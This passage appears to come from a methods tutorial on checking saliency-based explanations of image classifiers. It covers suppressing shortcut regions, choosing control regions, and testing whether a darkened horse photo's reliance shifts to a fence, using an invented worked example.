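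But the combined change also boosts the task regions, so it doesn't show that the shortcut regions caused the gap. Suppressing the shortcut regions alone narrowed the gap for faces and birds, and narrowed it by 13.8 points for the transformer on chest X-rays. It helped little or not at all with tissue and skin. Hospitals and source collections can differ in staining, colour or resolution across the whole image, so there may be no shortcut region to suppress.

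Unlike ordinary clustering, the method requires the tester to know which attribute to suspect, have labels for it and train a reference model on balanced data. So it can't discover an unsuspected source tag the way SpRAy did. Achara and colleagues suggest using other tools to find candidate attributes and testing them one at a time. They didn't blur or darken their images, so their groups don't show how a model's evidence changes under perturbation.

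### Testing a cluster found under perturbation

The same kind of intervention can test whether a move between clusters reflects a change in what the model depends on. Suppose darkening 20 horse photographs moves their saliency maps from the horse to the fence. The model may depend more on the fence in the darkened photographs than in the originals. Testing this requires changing the fence in both versions of each photograph, and doing the same to a control region of equal size and shape, such as a strip of hedge with similar contrast.

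The tester should replace the region in the clean photograph before darkening the image, so that the replacement has the same lighting as its surroundings. The order matters even more with blur, because blurring first would spread some of the fence's pixels beyond the mask.

For each version, the tester records how far the raw score for "horse" falls. In an invented example, the results for one photograph are:

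| Version | Fall after replacing the fence | Fall after replacing the control region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Darkened | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The control region also matters more in the darkened version, perhaps because darkening makes the model easier to disturb. Subtracting the control region's effect from the fence's leaves 0.1 for the clean version and 1.5 for the darkened one, so dependence on the fence has grown by 1.4. If this difference is positive for 16 of the 20 photographs, the result is unlikely to be luck, because with no real effect, 16 or more would be positive only about 0.6% of the time.

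If replacing the fence lowers the score equally in both versions, the model was using the fence both times and the clean maps failed to show it. If it lowers the score in neither, the saliency method may be at fault, or the fence and the animal may each be enough for the answer. Replacing both at once distinguishes these two cases. For example, if the score is 5 when the fence, the animal or both are present and 1 when neither is, replacing the fence alone has no effect, but replacing both lowers the score by 4.

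The region must be chosen independently of the test result. Covering the top patches of an occlusion map again on the same photograph, for example, is bound to lower the score, because those patches were picked for lowering it. The tester can outline the fences by hand. If the fence is always in the same place, the tester can instead choose the region from half of the photographs in the cluster and test it on the other half.

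Replacing the fence in darkened photographs whose maps stayed on the animal provides a useful comparison. If the clusters reflect what the model uses, the replacement should affect the prediction less in these photographs than in those whose maps moved to the fence. If it affects the prediction just as much, the model may well rely on the fence in the dark, but the clusters don't show in which photographs.
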